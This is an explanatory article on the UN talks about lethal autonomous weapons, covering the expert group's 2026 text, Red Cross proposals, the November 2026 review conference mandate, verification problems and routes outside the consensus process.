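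This veto gives a government more power than it needs to protect itself. If the other 127 parties adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons, Russia could decline to join and would remain as free as it is now, but the veto also lets it stop them from adopting the protocol among themselves. Defenders of consensus reply that rules on weapons achieve little without the states that build those weapons. Consensus has sometimes worked, as in 1995, when the parties banned blinding lasers before they came into general use. But few armies had much use for blinding lasers, whereas many want autonomous drones.

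The parties decided in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, when the parties created a formal group of governmental experts. In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. The Japan Times (2021) reported that the 2021 review conference ended without progress because Japan, the United States and others blocked any move towards binding rules. According to a United Nations report (2025), the parties told the group in 2023 to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its text on 4 September 2026.

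### The two-tier approach

Most treaty proposals have two tiers. The upper tier bans autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot predict or control, and the lower regulates the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supports this structure. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) endorses a paragraph in the group's July draft that prohibited using autonomous weapons where their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. A weapon that kept learning after launch, and might change what it identifies as a target, would probably fall under this ban.

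No weapon is perfectly predictable, however, so someone has to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. Armies are also unlikely to declare their own weapons unpredictable. The ban would therefore depend on testing, which the same draft required in realistic and varied conditions.

The lower tier sets limits on use. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, included limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks. It also provided for weapons that users could deactivate or that would self-destruct.

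These limits reinforce each other. Suppose civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre of a battlefield at random, once every ten hours on average. A weapon that searches one square kilometre for half an hour has about a 5% chance of meeting one. A weapon that searches 20 square kilometres for three hours will meet six on average, and has about one chance in 400 of meeting none. If it carries a single warhead, it can attack at most one of them. If it is programmed to attack only tanks, it should attack none of them unless it mistakes one for a tank.

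A treaty is unlikely to set numerical limits, because the right limits differ between an empty sea and a city. Commanders would have to choose them for each attack, as they already must under Pentagon policy. A treaty could still require commanders to record the limits before launch, so that investigators could compare them with the result.

### What the Red Cross would add

The ICRC does not seek a ban on all autonomous weapons, and its joint appeal with the UN secretary-general in August 2026 did not call for one (Fortune, *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target*, 2026). But the ICRC considers the experts' text too weak without two more rules.

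One proposal would prohibit autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of people, wording that echoes the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. This ban would not cover an autonomous weapon that attacks a crewed tank, because its software would be detecting the tank rather than the people inside. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation where weapons triggered by people would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire them.

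The other rule would allow autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian object can become a lawful target when an army uses it, but that use may end while a weapon is on its way. The ICRC's example is a bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian service. A petrol station is also not military by nature, so this rule would have prohibited the Zaporizhzhia attack with that kind of drone even if army lorries had refuelled there that morning.

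Armies would lose some useful options under this rule. They could not send an autonomous weapon to find and attack railway bridges an enemy was using for supplies. They could still attack a particular bridge with a missile guided to coordinates a person had chosen, so the loss would be limited. Earlier drafts of the experts' text contained this rule, but the July draft did not.

### Meaningful human control as a treaty standard

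In 2013, campaigners began calling for "meaningful human control", which includes being able to stop a weapon. An officer sending a drone to a fuel depot may understand it well and limit its flight to ten minutes, but if the drone has no radio, the officer cannot stop it after launch. Governments disagree about whether control before launch is enough.

According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked delegates whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and attacks a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control beforehand. The drafts left the question open by calling for "context appropriate human judgment and control", in the version that ThePrint quoted in March 2026.

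In den Bosch presented the final text to delegates the week after the group adopted it by consensus. The session is recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript. He said the text required control and human judgment to ensure that attacks comply with the law, and specified how people exercise both. He said it also required that people be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

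That may be weaker than what the group had before. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats removed a requirement for "predictable and reliable" operation in the last 15 hours of the talks. Austria's delegate gave the report some support by complaining in the recorded session that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone.

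The ICRC had called predictability and reliability essential a few weeks earlier. An army that knows its software mistakes one tractor in five for a tank would satisfy a duty to understand the weapon, but not a duty to make it reliable. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but still thought it sufficient for launching negotiations.

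### A drone that loses contact after launch

The adopted definition covers a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as a result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes it in full. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the last day of the expert talks that the words "is capable of" govern the rest. The engineers' purpose in designing the system does not matter.

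Whether the definition covers a drone that loses contact therefore depends on what the drone can do by itself. If a pilot has picked a lorry and the software only keeps following it, a person has selected the target, so the drone probably falls outside the definition. If the drone can look for its own target when jamming cuts the link, it is covered even if the pilot never loses contact. A drone built without an antenna is covered if its software chooses what to hit.

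The chair also clarified the phrase "specific group of targets", which resembles the Pentagon's exemption for "specific target groups". He said it means a group that the attack's planners have identified themselves, such as a particular formation, and not a category from which the weapon chooses. On this reading, an army could not escape the definition by instructing a drone to attack any fuel tank it found at a depot. The reading does not settle how the definition applies if a formation scatters before the drones arrive.

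The drone can be covered and still be lawful. Türkiye stated for the record that the text does not require constant direct control at every phase and allows autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person authorised earlier. It gave self-protection and navigation as examples and did not mention attacks, but its wording leaves room for them. Russia wants each state to choose its own methods of control. Under such readings, a drone that had lost contact could carry on and attack if someone had set its limits beforehand.

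A weapon that destroyed itself after a set time, as the December draft envisaged, would then stop posing a danger, but until that point news of a ceasefire could not reach it. A stricter rule would require any drone that loses contact to abandon the attack unless a person has already picked the exact target. Armies facing heavy jamming would resist this rule because it would take away the main advantage of the newest drones.

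The definition would also leave out the strike on the school at Minab, because a person approved that target. SIPRI (2025) warned that states may be missing an opportunity to connect the talks on autonomous weapons with wider discussions of military AI, which cover software that proposes targets.

### The review conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations had grown quickly. At the experts' meeting in March 2026, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of their draft rose in one week from over 40 to over 70, according to the peace organisation WILPF. By the middle of the November conference in Geneva, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in support of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Jurist, a legal news service, describes them more cautiously as "supporting or open to" a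 binding agreement. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort.

Russia had said in September that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI, that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that such weapons could reduce the harm of war. At the conference it also raised procedural objections. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. Like Russia, it maintains that existing law is sufficient. Türkiye had also said in September that the experts' work should not become a step towards a binding agreement.

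*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the week. Løvold openly favours a treaty, and some of his information comes from hallway conversations. On Monday Russia blocked the agenda. A majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening the disputed words were in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".

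At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegates said they had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By 3:30 both terms had been removed, and the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

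The expert group will write the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The conference's Swiss president called the compromise a "significant step forward". It is at least a small step beyond the 2023 mandate, under which the group had to write only elements of an instrument. But Russia or the United States can still block the group's text, its recommendation or the parties' final decision.

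The closed drafting sessions also make it harder for citizens to hold their governments accountable. Voters in the United States can read their government's public statements, but they depend on leaks to learn which words its diplomats asked to delete. Publishing each proposed change with the name of the state that proposed it would help without weakening any state's veto.

### Whether existing law is enough

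The American and Russian argument about existing law is partly right. A commander who releases a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians in a crowded town already breaks the law, even if no treaty mentions autonomous weapons. But general duties give engineers and officers little guidance on how long a drone may search or how reliable its software must be. Austria fears that each government will answer these questions differently, producing a "myriad of national approaches".

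If a treaty only spelled out existing duties, states that already observe them would give up very little by joining. Their resistance suggests they expect some of the details to restrict them. They do have a legitimate reason to hesitate, because a detailed rule written in 2028 might forbid a weapon that turned out to be more accurate than the alternatives. The two-tier approach reduces this risk by allowing accurate weapons within limits, but the proposed ban on targeting people would apply no matter how accurate the weapons became.

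In den Bosch told Reuters that some states want new rules because existing law places duties on states and individuals, not on machines. A treaty would not by itself close the resulting gaps in criminal responsibility, because the International Criminal Court would still have to apply its own rules on intent. But a treaty could require each member to criminalize launching an autonomous weapon without setting its limits. A prosecutor would then have to prove what an officer did before the launch, which is easier than proving that the officer intended a particular death.

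Opponents also complain that nobody has settled what an autonomous weapon is. A simple ban could outlaw automatic guns that ships rely on, such as the Phalanx, in service since 1980, as Sari (2026) notes. The two-tier approach avoids this problem because a gun that fires only at fast incoming objects near its ship could meet the approach's limits fairly easily.

The September definition weakens the complaint, since all the parties accepted it. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the Dutch foreign minister's remark that 128 countries had agreed to the text. That is the number of parties, so the figure shows that no party objected, not that 128 governments actively supported the text. According to EJIL: Talk!, the definition's scope may not be settled. In a network, one sensor may spot a target, a second may confirm it and a weapon elsewhere may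 fire. Read literally, the definition could make any of these part of an autonomous weapon, and states might then have to review the legality of equipment that nobody thinks of as a weapon.

### Why compliance is hard to verify

As with the nuclear pledges, a state could replace the software after inspectors had left. New software could let a drone attack without the pilot's approval it previously needed, and the drone would look the same. Few armies would let inspectors read the software anyway, because an enemy who knew how a weapon recognised tanks could disguise its own. Türkiye insisted in September that nothing in the experts' text should require states to share source code or training data.

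Physical limits on an autonomous weapon are easier to check than human judgment. A drone's battery limits how long it can search, its warheads limit how many targets it can attack, and it needs a receiver to be deactivated remotely. Inspectors could examine all of these without reading any code, but they could not see whether a commander understood the weapon or spent enough time choosing the area. A treaty that relied on physical limits would therefore be harder to break secretly than one about human judgment, though it would also be cruder.

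Investigators could also check wrecked drones for forbidden software. If one in ten of an army's drones ran such software, reading a random sample of 30 wrecks would give a 96% chance of finding at least one violation. If one in 100 did, the chance would be 26%. The method would fail if the software were encrypted, and outsiders would have to trust whichever army had collected the wrecks. States could instead give an international body a digital fingerprint of each approved program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. Investigators could compare it with the fingerprint of the software on a recovered drone without learning how the software works, although a state determined to cheat might build a computer that reported a false fingerprint.

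These methods could detect some violations after a battle, but they would not stop a state from preparing to cheat. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then ran a huge secret programme. The ban on blinding lasers has no inspections either but has held up much better, probably because armies gain little by breaking it. Autonomous drones are more like biological weapons in this respect, because a state that cheated during a war might gain a lot.

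The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) attributes much of the resistance to such agreements to governments' worries about giving opponents an advantage. A treaty could address these worries by letting members develop defences, suspend a rule if an enemy broke it, or withdraw after giving notice. The worries apply mainly to limits on what a weapon may do. A duty to test weapons and record attacks would benefit an army that complied, even if its enemy did not, because fewer of its weapons would attack its own soldiers.

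### Routes around the veto

States that want binding rules can negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots* cites the precedent of landmines, which a CCW protocol restricts and a separate 1997 treaty bans. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty, yet the legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost ended. The treaty's weakness became clear in 2025, when Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave it because they feared Russia, which had remained free to use mines.

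The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block it. Its resolutions don't bind states, but it can start treaty talks or adopt a finished text. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3 a few days later. If Russia blocked a protocol in 2028, the Assembly could adopt it by a similar vote, but it could not make Russia join. Klare (2026) reports that the Assembly also looked beyond autonomous weapons, arranging a meeting in June 2026 on military AI in general, including targeting and decision-making tools. The United States did not attend the meeting.

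Voluntary agreements are quicker to reach. The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023. More than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. The endorsing states promised legal reviews, testing, training against automation bias, and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. These commitments cover deviations more directly than the UN text does. But the declaration has no inspectors, and a government can ignore it without breaking international law, as with most of the nuclear pledges.

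The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) also produce voluntary texts, and support for them has fallen. China endorsed the declaration from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. More than 60 countries, including the United States but not China, signed the one from Seoul in 2024, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed, and the United States and China did not. That text was meant to turn the earlier principles into practical steps, which may explain part of the decline.

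| Route | Participation | Binding? | Can one state block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW expert group, 2027–28 | 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and China | Undecided | Yes |
| Separate treaty | No talks yet; 98 states support a binding agreement or are open to one | Yes, for states that join | No |
| UN General Assembly | 193 member states | Resolutions are not, but a treaty it adopts binds those that join | No |
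| Political Declaration | More than 50 states by late 2024, without China or Russia | No | No |
| REAIM summit text of 2026 | 35 states, without the United States or China | No | No |

A separate treaty would probably begin with states that have few autonomous weapons. It could still affect other states if its members refused to buy weapons that broke the rules, supply parts for them, or let allies operate them from members' territory. Manufacturers that wanted to sell to both members and non-members would have a reason to build in the required limits. Ratification would also bring the subject before national parliaments, whereas a government can usually endorse a voluntary declaration, or decline to sign the next one, without asking its legislature.
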